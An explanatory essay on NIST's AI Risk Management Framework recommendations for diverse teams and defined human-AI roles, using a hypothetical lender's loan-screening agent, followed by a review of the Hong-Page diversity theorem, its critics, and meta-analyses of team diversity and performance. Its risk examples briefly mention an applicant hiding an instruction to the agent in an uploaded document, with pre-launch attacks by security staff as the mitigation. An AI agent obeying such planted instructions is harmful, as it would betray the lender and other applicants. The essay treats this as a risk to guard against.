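# Diverse Teams and the Division of Roles Between People and AI in AI Risk Decisions

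## AI risk decisions and what the frameworks ask for

An AI risk decision is a decision about what could go wrong with an AI system, how serious it would be, or what to do about it. Companies that build AI systems make these decisions, and so do the hospitals, banks, employers and public offices that buy and use the systems. Most follow, at least loosely, a routine much older than AI. They list the possible harms, estimate how bad each would be, choose what to do about it, and monitor the system once it is running.

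In the United States, the main public guidance on AI risk decisions comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023. Much of the framework concerns software testing and documentation, but it also recommends that a diverse team inform AI risk decisions, and that organisations define who does what when people and AI systems work together and who oversees the AI.

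### The steps of a risk decision

A lender might plan to introduce an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out a multi-step task by itself. The agent would read each loan application, with its payslips and bank statements, and recommend approving it, refusing it or asking for more information. Before the agent handles a real application, the lender has to decide which risks the agent poses, how serious they are and whether to accept them.

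The work starts with risk identification, which means listing possible harms before anyone rates or treats them. The agent might misread a self-employed applicant's irregular income, follow an instruction that a dishonest applicant has hidden in an uploaded document, or recommend refusal more often for some groups than for others with the same finances. Loan officers might also come to trust the agent so much that they stop opening the files. Testing the software alone would not reveal this last risk, because it arises from how the officers and the agent work together.

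NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out what an organisation should achieve, places this step in a function called "map". The other three functions are "measure", "manage", and "govern", which covers the policies and responsibilities behind the rest. To map a system, an organisation writes down its purpose, its users, the laws that apply, the limits of the AI's knowledge, any components from outside suppliers, and the likely effects on individuals and groups. NIST says this is hard because the people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot see or control the other parts, so later stages can undermine good intentions at earlier ones. For example, the engineers who tuned the lender's agent may never have met a loan officer. After mapping, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

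Measurement comes next. NIST asks for the likelihood and the magnitude of each impact on the list, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public reports of incidents and feedback from outsiders, and then for tests, both before launch and regularly afterwards. Some invented figures show how the steps depend on one another. Suppose the lender receives 20,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from self-employed people. The agent makes a wrong recommendation in 3% of the self-employed cases and in 0.5% of the rest:

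- self-employed: 2,000 × 0.03 = 60 wrong recommendations
- everyone else: 18,000 × 0.005 = 90 wrong recommendations
- overall error rate: 150 ÷ 20,000 = 0.75%

A self-employed applicant is six times as likely as anyone else to get a wrong recommendation, which the overall error rate of 0.75% does not show. The lender will discover this only if somebody thought to measure the self-employed separately. The lender makes 30 wrong decisions if its loan officers catch half of the 60 wrong recommendations, and 60 if they have stopped checking.

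The lender then chooses how to respond to each risk. It can reduce the risk, pass some of the cost to someone else (through insurance or a supplier's contract, for instance), avoid the risk by dropping the use, or accept it. Accepting a risk makes sense only in relation to a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk the organisation has said it is willing to bear. NIST asks organisations to set and record that tolerance, and to record the risks that nobody can or will measure, since these would otherwise be overlooked.

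Organisations keep the results in a risk register, the written list of identified risks with an owner and a decision for each. Part of the lender's might look like this:

| Possible harm | Rating | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads irregular income of self-employed applicants | About 60 wrong recommendations a year | Reduce: a loan officer reads these files in full | Head of lending |
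| Applicant hides an instruction to the agent in a document | Rare, costly if it works | Reduce: security staff attack the agent before launch | Head of security |
| Agent slows down at the end of the month | Frequent, minor | Accept | Operations manager |

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft on technology risk in general, describes how individual units' risk registers can contribute to a single enterprise-wide risk profile, so that senior leaders can weigh technology risks against the organisation's other risks.

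Monitoring leads back to the first step, because applicants change, the supplier updates the model and fraudsters learn. NIST expects organisations to repeat the mapping step as a system's uses and effects change. The process has a weak point in that step, where people list the possible harms. An organisation can correct a bad rating when it gets better figures, but a harm that nobody listed has no rating to correct, and nobody is responsible for it or tests for it. Most of the argument for a varied team is about listing harms that would otherwise be missed.

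### Who takes part

NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework that suggests actions for each recommendation, lists the positions whose risk responsibilities an organisation should define. They range from the board and senior management through product managers, designers, developers and testers to procurement, audit and oversight staff. At the lender, the developers know how the agent works and where it tends to fail. Risk and legal staff know what the law forbids and what the lender has promised its regulators. The loan officers, who will use the agent, know what real applications look like, including the messy ones. Applicants know how a wrong refusal affects a household, and they are the only one of these groups that does not work for the lender or its supplier.

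NIST makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk and says that a diverse team "informs" those decisions. A team can therefore find a problem and still lose the argument over what to do about it. NIST also recommends that organisations manage testing separately from development. It describes structures in which testers report through the risk function or directly to executives, to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project that has already cost a lot of money.

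### GOVERN 3.1: a diverse team

The third heading of the "govern" function, GOVERN 3, concerns "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" and contains both recommendations about people. Under GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team informs decisions on mapping, measuring and managing AI risks throughout a system's life. NIST describes this diversity as covering "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds".

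That list mixes two kinds of diversity that researchers who study teams treat separately. Demographic diversity means differences in traits such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability, while task-related diversity means differences in discipline, job function, expertise or work experience. "Disciplines", "experience" and "expertise" mostly refer to task-related diversity, and "backgrounds" could refer to either. A lender that put a statistician, a lawyer and a former loan officer on its team would satisfy much of GOVERN 3.1 even if all three were men of the same age.

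NIST says that a team with varied experience, disciplines and backgrounds is better at anticipating risks, and so better equipped to manage them. Elsewhere in the framework, it says that a diverse team shares ideas and assumptions about a technology's purpose more openly, which creates chances for problems to surface. One of these claims could be true without the other, since people with varied knowledge may together hold more of the relevant facts but not share them in a meeting. NIST simply asserts both claims. The Playbook lists nine references under GOVERN 3.1, including a field experiment on biased programming, a review of research on work groups and a *Harvard Business Review* article on hiring, but NIST does not indicate which of them supports which claim.

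The suggested actions are mostly about hiring and about what happens to people after they arrive. NIST suggests that management:

- define policies and hiring practices that promote interdisciplinary roles and skills, and that lead to diversity in both demographics and domain expertise;
- give staff the resources they need, and let them raise concerns without fear of reprisal;
- set policies that help the organisation take up new insights in its existing practice;
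- bring in outside experts where its own people lack the knowledge;
- encourage those who work on AI to cooperate with the staff responsible for non-discrimination, accessibility and human resources, and with employee groups.

The advice on consulting outsiders is probably the most useful for a small organisation. A lender with forty employees cannot hire one person from every group that applies for loans, but it can pay a debt adviser or a disability organisation for two days of work. NIST notes that such consultation may be necessary where a team lacks "lived experiences or disciplinary expertise". It also warns that unstated incentives can cancel the benefits of a diverse team when senior leaders are not committed. If the lender's project manager earns a bonus for launching by June, a well-chosen team's request in May for another month of testing may be refused.

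The Playbook entry doesn't specify a team size or a minimum mix of skills. It also gives no method for checking whether a diverse team identified more risks than another team would have, so an organisation could carry out all the suggested actions without learning whether they helped.

### GOVERN 3.2: defined roles for people and AI

Under GOVERN 3.2, NIST asks organisations for policies that define who is responsible for what, both in "human-AI configurations" and in the oversight of AI systems. A human-AI configuration sets out what the AI does, what people do, and who has the final say. One of NIST's suggested actions uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which an organisation formally treats an AI system as a member of a mostly human team. The broader sense is more practical because the lender needs to decide who has the final say whether or not anyone treats the agent as a team member.

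NIST's stated reason here is a little thin. It repeats the case for breadth, this time listing the relevant expertise: technical, legal, compliance, social science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). It then describes clear role definitions as part of any effective effort to manage risk. Its most specific point is that organisations should distinguish the people who use an AI system from the people who oversee it.

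At the lender, a loan officer uses the agent's recommendation to handle a single application, while an overseer, the person assigned to monitor an AI system and able to correct or stop it, looks at the pattern across thousands. The loan officer is unlikely to notice that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled since March, because each officer sees only a few of them. The overseer may notice the increase without knowing what went wrong in any particular file. If the lender never separates the two jobs, the officers can reasonably assume that someone at head office is checking the agent when head office is relying on them to do it.

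NIST therefore suggests that an organisation define the roles of those who use, interact with or monitor the system, and set separate proficiency standards and training for operating it and for overseeing it. The organisation should choose its human-AI configurations with its risk tolerance in mind, record the risks and outcomes of each, and plan for the known difficulties of working with AI. NIST also suggests answering in writing how far the organisation has documented the appropriate level of human involvement in AI-supported decisions, and how the accountable person will respond if the AI's accuracy changes, whether because of an attack or a shift in business conditions.

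NIST's references for GOVERN 3.2 include two papers on problems with human oversight. One, by Ben Green, is about the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The other, by Madeleine Clare Elish, is about "moral crumple zones", Elish's term for people who take the blame when a system over which they had little control fails.

### The dispute over the diversity language

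The future of GOVERN 3.1 is uncertain. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST now displays a notice of this instruction above the framework's online text and states that it is working on a revised version. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

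"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI. It does not have the older meaning of machines that surpass people at everything. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the new title, although the description of its main picture still refers to "areas of AI". The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, also uses the term in a framework for its examiners.

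The Action Plan placed the instruction to NIST in a section on free speech, next to a proposal that the government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them free from "top-down ideological bias". The argument there is about what AI systems produce, so it has little bearing on who should sit on a lender's risk team. The administration made its case against workplace diversity programmes elsewhere, chiefly in an executive order of January 2025, arguing that many of them break civil-rights law and put group identity ahead of individual merit.

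This case has some force when applied to GOVERN 3.1. The Playbook suggests "hiring practices that lead to demographic and domain expertise diversity", but US law forbids employers to hire or assign people because of their race or sex. A company can follow the suggestion lawfully, for example by advertising more widely, but a careless reader could take it as a reason to choose candidates by race or sex. One can also object in principle that picking a colleague to represent a group assumes its members think alike. NIST is also a technical agency whose voluntary framework depends on organisations of all political views being willing to use it. On this argument, if the aim is to find more risks, NIST could ask for the knowledge it wants and leave demographics out.

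Supporters of the language can answer that NIST's reason for it is practical, since it concerns noticing harms and involves no quota. Some of those harms are themselves defined by demographic traits. US law bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age or marital status, among other grounds, so lenders have to look for such discrimination whatever NIST's wording, and people who have experienced it may know where to look. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader will find out within minutes that the upload page does not work, while a team of sighted engineers may never check. Deleting the language could also affect more than GOVERN 3.1. NIST uses similar language in MAP 1.2, on the people who establish a system's context, and in its general account of how to identify risks. That account mentions diverse internal teams together with consultation of users and affected communities, so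 a hasty edit might remove the consultation as well.

The two sides disagree less about the practical advice than the politics suggests. Removing the word "demographics" would still leave disciplines, experience and expertise, which few people object to. GOVERN 3.2 hardly depends on the heading above it and could appear anywhere in the framework. The two sides still dispute whether demographic diversity helps a team find risks beyond those found through varied expertise and consultation with affected people. This is a factual question that neither the Action Plan nor the Playbook settles.

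### The European Union and the international standard

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, encourages diverse teams but does not require them. Under Article 95, the EU's AI Office and the member states must help organisations draw up voluntary codes of conduct. The codes can include inclusive and diverse design of AI systems, "including through the establishment of inclusive and diverse development teams" and through the participation of stakeholders. The Act's preamble mentions gender balance in this connection. The codes can cover any AI system, and organisations that only use AI can adopt them too, so a European lender could sign one. They are supposed to have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress, which is more than NIST suggests under GOVERN 3.1. The Act is much firmer about roles, since its provisions on human oversight, in Articles 14 and 26, are binding for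 high-risk systems.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Companies can hire an auditor to certify that they meet it. Top management must assign the responsibilities and authorities for the AI management system and make them known inside the organisation. An annex of controls adds that the organisation should define and allocate AI roles according to its needs, and set up a way for people to report concerns. The accompanying guidance names areas that may need someone in charge, including risk management, impact assessment, safety, privacy, data quality and human oversight. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

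The international standard is more cautious than NIST about the make-up of teams. Its guidance advises organisations to consider the need for diverse expertise when they staff an AI system. It mentions demographic groups only as an example, for cases where the system's design requires including them because of its training data. For the lender, that would mean asking which applicants the agent's training data covers poorly, and whether anyone on the project knows enough about those applicants to notice the agent's mistakes about them.

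## How a varied team could notice more risks

NIST says that a varied team anticipates risks better, and there are three plausible reasons why it might. People who know different things may together identify more of the possible harms. Their mistakes in estimating how serious a harm is may be less alike. They may also question one another more closely. A separate argument for variety is that people whom an AI system could harm have a right to a say in decisions about it, even if they notice no risks that the experts missed.

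These arguments call for different arrangements. If the lender only wants wider coverage, it can ask a debt adviser for a written list of harms. To benefit from closer questioning, it needs the adviser in the meeting. To get more varied estimates, it should collect each person's figure before any discussion, because estimates tend to converge once people hear one another's. And if applicants have a right to a say, the lender must hear from them even if it has already identified every risk.

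### Covering more of the possible harms

Suppose that n people look for harms, and that each notices a particular harm with probability p, independently of the others. Each person misses it with probability 1 − p, so they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them notices is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take the risk that the lender's agent misreads the irregular income of self-employed applicants. Suppose that a software engineer has a 0.05 chance of thinking of it, while a former loan officer, who has read hundreds of such files, has a 0.5 chance. These figures are invented, but they make the mechanism easy to see:

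- five engineers: 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%
- four engineers and one loan officer: 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.5 = 59%

The lender would need eighteen engineers to do as well as four engineers and a loan officer.

The swap has a cost, because the loan officer is worse at spotting technical risks. Suppose the chances are reversed for the risk that an applicant hides an instruction to the agent in a document, so that an engineer notices it with probability 0.5 and a loan officer with probability 0.05. Replacing one engineer lowers the team's chance of noticing this risk only from 97% to 94%. The other four engineers would probably have noticed it anyway, so the team loses little with the fifth. Further swaps bring less and cost more:

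| Team | Notices misread income | Notices hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 engineers | 23% | 97% |
| 4 engineers, 1 loan officer | 59% | 94% |
| 3 engineers, 2 loan officers | 79% | 89% |
| 2 engineers, 3 loan officers | 89% | 79% |

If the two harms matter equally, the third swap has no net benefit. Most of the benefit comes from the first person with a different background.

The example assumes that people notice problems independently, but engineers who trained together may all miss the same things. In the extreme case, five engineers together have the same 5% chance of noticing the income problem as one, and adding a loan officer helps even more than the table suggests. If the whole team works from the supplier's checklist, however, the loan officer may miss the problem too. The example also assumes that the loan officer has a much better chance of noticing the problem than an engineer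 does. If a new member's chance is only 5%, like each engineer's, the team's chance stays at 23%, however different that person's background appears.

Finally, the example assumes that whoever notices a risk mentions it and that the team writes it down. This assumption is a serious weakness, because people in groups often fail to share what only they know. If the loan officer mentions only half of what they notice, the 59% falls to 39%. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which take up a team's time. And no mix of engineers and loan officers will find a harm that neither would recognise.

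### Making less similar mistakes

Once a harm is in the risk register, the team has to estimate how often it will happen. Suppose that several people each estimate how many wrong recommendations self-employed applicants will receive in a year, and the lender takes the average. Each estimate has variance s², a measure of how widely it scatters. Any two estimates have correlation r, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The sum of n such estimates has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

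s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If four people's estimates each have variance s² and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average is s²(0.6 + 0.4/4) = 0.7s². Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces it to s²(0.2 + 0.8/4) = 0.4s².

Adding people shrinks only the part of the formula that contains n. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance stays above 0.6s² even with a thousand people, while two people with a correlation of 0.2 are enough to bring it down to 0.6s². The lender may therefore learn more from one estimate by someone who reasons differently than from ten by colleagues with the same training. The formula also applies to estimates from AI models, whose errors are often correlated.

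The formula describes only the scatter, though. If everyone relies on the supplier's optimistic test results and guesses 30 too low, the average will also be 30 too low. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally good at estimating. An outsider who knows little about lending might lower r but raise s², which could make the average less accurate.

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, has popularised a related equation, the "diversity prediction theorem":

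group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the estimates

The group's error here is the error of its average estimate, and the spread is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from that average. The equation holds for any set of numbers. Suppose the true figure is 60 wrong recommendations a year, and compare two teams:

| Estimates | Average | Average individual squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
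|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 45, 50 | 45 | 237.5 | 12.5 | 225 |
| 40, 50, 70, 100 | 65 | 550 | 525 | 25 |

The members of the second team are individually worse estimators, but some guess too high and others too low, so most of their errors cancel out.

More spread does not necessarily mean less error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, explains that the spread and the average individual error both depend on the same estimates, so nobody can raise one and hold the other fixed. If the person in the first team who guessed 50 guesses 200 instead, the spread rises from 12.5 to about 4,600, but the group's squared error also rises, from 225 to about 506. Romaniega finds the mistake of assuming that more spread means less error in one of Page's lectures, and notes that Page avoids it in a book, where he advises against simply choosing the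 most varied group. Spread helps when it comes from knowledgeable people, some of whom guess too high and others too low. The lender can't confirm that it has such people until it learns the true figure, so the equation is more useful for explaining a good estimate afterwards than for choosing a team.

### Questioning one another more closely

The two formulas treat people as if they worked alone, but in a meeting people also affect what their colleagues notice. Engineers who have always received a monthly salary may build an agent that expects one payslip a month, and never mention the assumption because nobody in the room would doubt it. If a loan officer asks how the agent handles a builder with three invoices a year, the engineers have to state the assumption, and one of them may then spot further problems. People may also prepare more carefully if they expect someone to disagree with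 them.

On this argument, a new member contributes their own work and improves everyone else's. If the loan officer's presence doubled each engineer's chance of noticing the income problem, from 0.05 to 0.10, the team's chance would rise from 59% to 67%.

The effect could also be negative. Hong and Page (2004), whose paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* is famous for its case for diverse groups, warn that groups whose members have different identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating, and less mutual respect and trust. If the engineers ignore everything the loan officer says, the lender in effect has only four engineers, with a 19% chance of noticing the income problem, compared with 23% for five. The lender can't calculate which of these effects to expect, so this argument depends more than the others on experiments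 with real groups.

### The Hong-Page theorem

Hong and Page wanted to know whether a varied group of less able people can beat a group of the most able. In their model, a group searches for the best solution to a problem, and all members agree on the value of every solution. Each member has a personal rule for finding better solutions and stops when they can't improve the solution with it. The next member then continues from that point. The group stops only when no member can improve the solution.

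A small example from Romaniega shows how this works. There are four solutions, a, b, c and d, with values ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Each column for a solver gives the solution at which that solver stops:

| Starting solution | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual but gets stuck at b. A hundred copies of Solver 1 get stuck there as well. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and Solver 1 can then finish the job, so together they reach d from every starting point. Even Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, more than any number of copies of Solver 1. (Romaniega writes that no group can beat Solver 1 in this example without including it, but the averages show otherwise.)

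Hong and Page first tested the idea in a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver searched the circle using a rule made up of three step lengths. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same at four steps and at eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three checks finds a higher value. With step lengths of up to 12, the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.56 as a group, while ten solvers chosen at random reached 94.53. With step lengths of up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. The best solvers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

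In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored only slightly lower, at 84.3, so choosing a group at random added variety with little loss of skill. The random group's advantage also shrank when Hong and Page enlarged the groups to twenty, because the group of top solvers then became more varied.

The theorem is a separate result, with these conditions:

- Solvers never make a solution worse.
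- The problem is difficult, so that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- The solvers are diverse, in the sense that for every solution except the best, at least one of them moves on from it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page draw solvers at random from this population, and the same solver can be drawn more than once. They prove that, with probability one, there are two group sizes, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best N₁ out of N. A large enough random group almost certainly includes every solver it needs to reach the best solution. The larger draw contains so many copies of the single best solver that the best N₁ are all copies of it, and they all get stuck where it does.

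### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticizes both the theorem and the simulation. She first gives a counterexample in which two solutions have equal value. The solvers move back and forth between them, which satisfies the diversity condition, but they never find anything better. The theorem needs an extra assumption to rule out such ties.

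The more damaging objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best solver at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of that one solver. The theorem therefore compares the whole population with one of its members, after assuming that only the whole population can always solve the problem. Because the result depends on these copies, it does not apply to hiring, where each applicant is a different person.

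Thompson also argues that the theorem does not explain the simulation. Every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point on the circle if the highest is more than twenty steps away, and this breaks the diversity condition. In Thompson's own runs of the simulation, groups with the maximum diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson therefore credits the simulation's result to randomness, which often improves algorithms.

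Page replied in 2015 that the counterexample broke a condition in his book, that some solvers can always find a better solution. Romaniega checked the book and found a weaker condition, which the counterexample satisfies. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant and says that Thompson misses how social scientists use mathematics, but concedes that the point about randomness is valuable. Kuehn suggests that a rule for breaking ties would repair the theorem. Romaniega answers that such a rule would only choose between the two tied solutions, leaving the solvers stuck. Assuming directly that somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution repairs the theorem but makes its conclusion even more obvious.

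The simulation has held up better. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it on 1,000 random landscapes (sets of values), and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They also reject Thompson's claim about randomness, because some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. This disagreement may come partly from how Hong and Page score diversity. They compare rules position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though both check the same three distances, and a group can get a top score while searching very few places.

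Grim and colleagues then found a limit to the result. On a random landscape, the rules that do best on one problem are no better than others on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest, whereas an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. When they made the values of neighbouring solutions similar, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of experts usually beat the more diverse groups. The outcome also depended on how the group worked together and how many different rules were available.

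Romaniega changed other assumptions and reversed the theorem. In this version, members can disagree, and one member of the diverse group makes one particular solution worse. The diverse group then sometimes gets stuck in a disagreement, while a less varied group of consistently competent members always finds the best solution. The reversal shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of assumptions. Romaniega doesn't offer it as a finding about real groups.

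Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* looks for the exact conditions under which diversity beats ability in voting, rather than in the search for solutions.

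### What the theorem means for real teams

Hong and Page's theorem and simulation show that picking the best individuals is not the right rule for every task. It does suit some tasks, and the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson points out in comments on the model that a coach should pick the fastest runners for a relay team. How much a person adds depends on what the others can already do. The lender should compare candidates for its risk team with the people already on it, since a candidate who would come fifth in a test of general ability may still be the most useful.

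Neither result justifies the lender choosing its team at random or ignoring competence. Hong and Page assume that every solver is competent enough never to make things worse. They also assume that everyone immediately recognises and accepts an improvement, which rarely happens in risk meetings, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out communication and learning. Their model also has only one correct answer, whereas a team listing harms wants to find many. The coverage formula fits that task better and needs far fewer assumptions.

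Whether variety or ability matters more probably also depends on the part of the risk decision. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, summarises earlier research as finding that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability matters more when it solves a difficult technical problem. The lender might therefore want varied people to estimate how often the agent will fail, and its most skilled security staff to work out how an attacker could manipulate the agent.

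### When a demographic difference is a difference in knowledge

Hong and Page's theorem concerns "functional diversity", meaning differences in how people picture a problem and try to solve it. They contrast this with "identity diversity", which in their usage includes training and expertise as well as demographic traits. They think it plausible that race, sex, age and experience influence how people think, but they do not prove it. Page (2007) goes further in *Making the Difference*, arguing that organisations with diverse employees often perform best because different "tools" achieve more in combination than separately. This argument holds only if the employees bring different tools.

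A demographic trait can sometimes help a person notice a particular harm, because it makes certain relevant experiences more likely. A woman who changed her surname when she married may realise that an agent could treat payslips in one name and bank statements in another as a sign of fraud. Someone who has taken parental leave may ask how the agent would handle six months of reduced pay. But the link is loose. A man who has worked in payroll may know more about parental leave than a woman who has never taken it. A background in security helps with noticing the risk of hidden instructions in documents, but the sex of the applicant or engineer almost certainly makes no difference. Two engineers of different ethnicity who took the same course and then worked for the same company may make much the same mistakes.

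The same caution applies to job titles. A lawyer and a statistician who have spent ten years on the same projects may by now share most of their assumptions.

When a lender knows what knowledge it lacks, asking for that knowledge and leaving demographics out is good advice. But a team often doesn't know what it is missing. A team that had never thought about changed surnames, for example, would not advertise for someone who had. Demographic variety might help protect against gaps that nobody can name in advance, though consulting a wide range of applicants might do so more directly. A field experiment with AI engineers tested part of the case for demographic variety by comparing the errors of people from the same and different groups.

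### The right of affected people to a say

When the lender accepts a risk, applicants bear much of it. The lender gains from faster and cheaper decisions, while a self-employed applicant whom it wrongly refuses may lose a house. Many people would consider it unfair to impose such a risk on applicants without letting them comment. This argument is about legitimacy, meaning whether those affected have reason to accept how the lender makes the decision. It would hold even if the lender's experts had already identified every risk.

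The applicants' right to a say does not depend on whether including them improves performance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has tried to base inclusion on performance, using Hong and Page's work to argue that including everyone in political decisions makes good decisions more likely. Romaniega objects that their theorem assumes competent participants, and that the same reasoning could support excluding people who fall below some threshold of ability. Anyone who defends the applicants' say only because it improves results has to give it up if the results do not improve.

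Legitimacy matters most when people disagree about values. Hong and Page assume that everyone rates solutions on the same scale. Romaniega points out that this assumption fails in politics, where reasonable people rank the same options differently. It can also fail in a risk decision. The lender and its applicants might agree that the agent will make 60 wrong recommendations a year but disagree about whether that is acceptable. Averaging more estimates will not settle this disagreement, because nobody has made an error of fact.

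The argument supports giving applicants a say but not the final decision, so the lender can listen to them and still launch the agent. Applicants also disagree with each other, so someone has to choose whom to hear. One could object that lending law and regulators already protect applicants' interests, and that an unhappy applicant can go to another lender. This objection is weaker where few other lenders will serve the applicant, or where applicants don't know that an AI agent has read their file.

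The argument also gives little support to hiring people from affected groups as a substitute for consulting them. An employee who is self-employed in the evenings has relevant experience, but other self-employed applicants did not choose that person to speak for them, and the lender pays the employee's salary. The lender would do more to meet the applicants' claim by consulting them or their organisations, publishing an explanation of the decision, and providing a way to challenge a refusal.

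## What research on groups finds about diversity

If the arguments for varied teams are right, such teams should do better work than uniform ones on at least some tasks. Researchers have tested this in thousands of teams, from sports teams to senior management. Very few of these teams assessed AI risks, but the results indicate roughly how large a benefit the lender could expect and what might prevent it.

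### How closely diversity and performance are related

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) published the largest on this subject, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They searched in 13 languages and found 615 usable reports containing 2,638 correlations between a team's diversity and its performance. It was a registered report, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and methods, and had the plan accepted, before collecting data. This left them less room to choose the analysis that gave the most attractive answer.

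Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.014 for demographic diversity and 0.042 for job-related diversity, which they define as differences in job function and length of service. The average was 0.020 for "cognitive" diversity, a mixed category that includes education, personality and values. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and the researchers had decided in advance to call a relationship below 0.1 insubstantial. All three averages are positive but well below that threshold.

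Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with diversity. Another way to understand it is to pick two teams at random and ask how often the more diverse one performs better. If both measures follow a bell curve, the answer for a correlation r is ½ + arcsin(r)/π:

| Type of diversity | Correlation | Share of variation | More diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|
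| Demographic | 0.014 | 0.02% | 50.4% of the time |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 0.18% | 51.3% of the time |
| Any type, in research and development teams | 0.058 | 0.34% | 51.8% of the time |
| Threshold for a substantial relationship | 0.100 | 1% | 53.2% of the time |

Someone who always bet on the team with more varied jobs would win about 51 bets in 100.

Results vary widely around the average, though. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations for job-related diversity lie between −0.15 and 0.23. At the bottom of that range the more diverse team does better 45% of the time, and at the top 57%. None of the task and team features they had planned to test accounted for as much as 5% of the variation.

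Job-related and cognitive diversity had a more positive relationship with performance when the task was complex, and diversity in general did when the team worked in research and development or had to produce something creative. Demographic diversity showed no such dependence on the task. Differences in degree subject, job function and nationality were associated with slightly better performance, while differences in age, ethnicity and values were not. The researchers suggest that differences help when they bring separate bodies of knowledge, although they admit that a small positive result for gender does not quite fit this explanation.

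These are almost all correlations in existing teams, so they don't show that diversity caused anything. For example, a successful company may find it easier to recruit widely. About 43% of the data concerns top management teams, and only 9% of the demographic correlations are about race or ethnicity. The demographic average may also be slightly too high, because the researchers found only about a third as many significant negative results as they would expect without selective publication. A straight-line correlation can also miss a benefit that levels off or reverses. Of the 534 English-language reports, 33 tested for a curve, and only one of those tested properly for a turning point.

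### Does task-related diversity help more?

Joshi and Roh (2009), in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, combined 39 studies of 8,757 teams in real organisations. The average correlation with performance was 0.04 for task-related diversity (education, function and length of service) and −0.03 for demographic diversity (ethnicity, gender and age). Both are close to zero, although earlier meta-analyses had encouraged the belief that task-related diversity helps teams and demographic diversity harms them. Gender and ethnic diversity had a more negative relationship with performance in sectors where most workers were of the same gender or ethnicity.

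Suzanne Bell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from 92 studies. Teams with more varied job functions tended to perform better, most clearly in design and product development, while teams with more gender and ethnic diversity tended to perform slightly worse. The negative results came from workplace studies, and gender and ethnic diversity made no difference in laboratory studies. This suggests that something about the workplaces, rather than the mix of people, was responsible.

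One candidate is the people who judge the teams. Hans van Dijk, Marloes van Engen and Daan van Knippenberg examined this in *Defying conventional wisdom* (2012), a meta-analysis of 146 studies and 612 correlations. Overall they found the familiar gap, with −0.02 for demographic and 0.05 for job-related diversity. They then separated studies in which somebody rated the team from studies that used a more objective measure, such as financial results or the number of correct answers. The detailed figures are in van Dijk (2013), *Diversity, Status, and Performance*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study:

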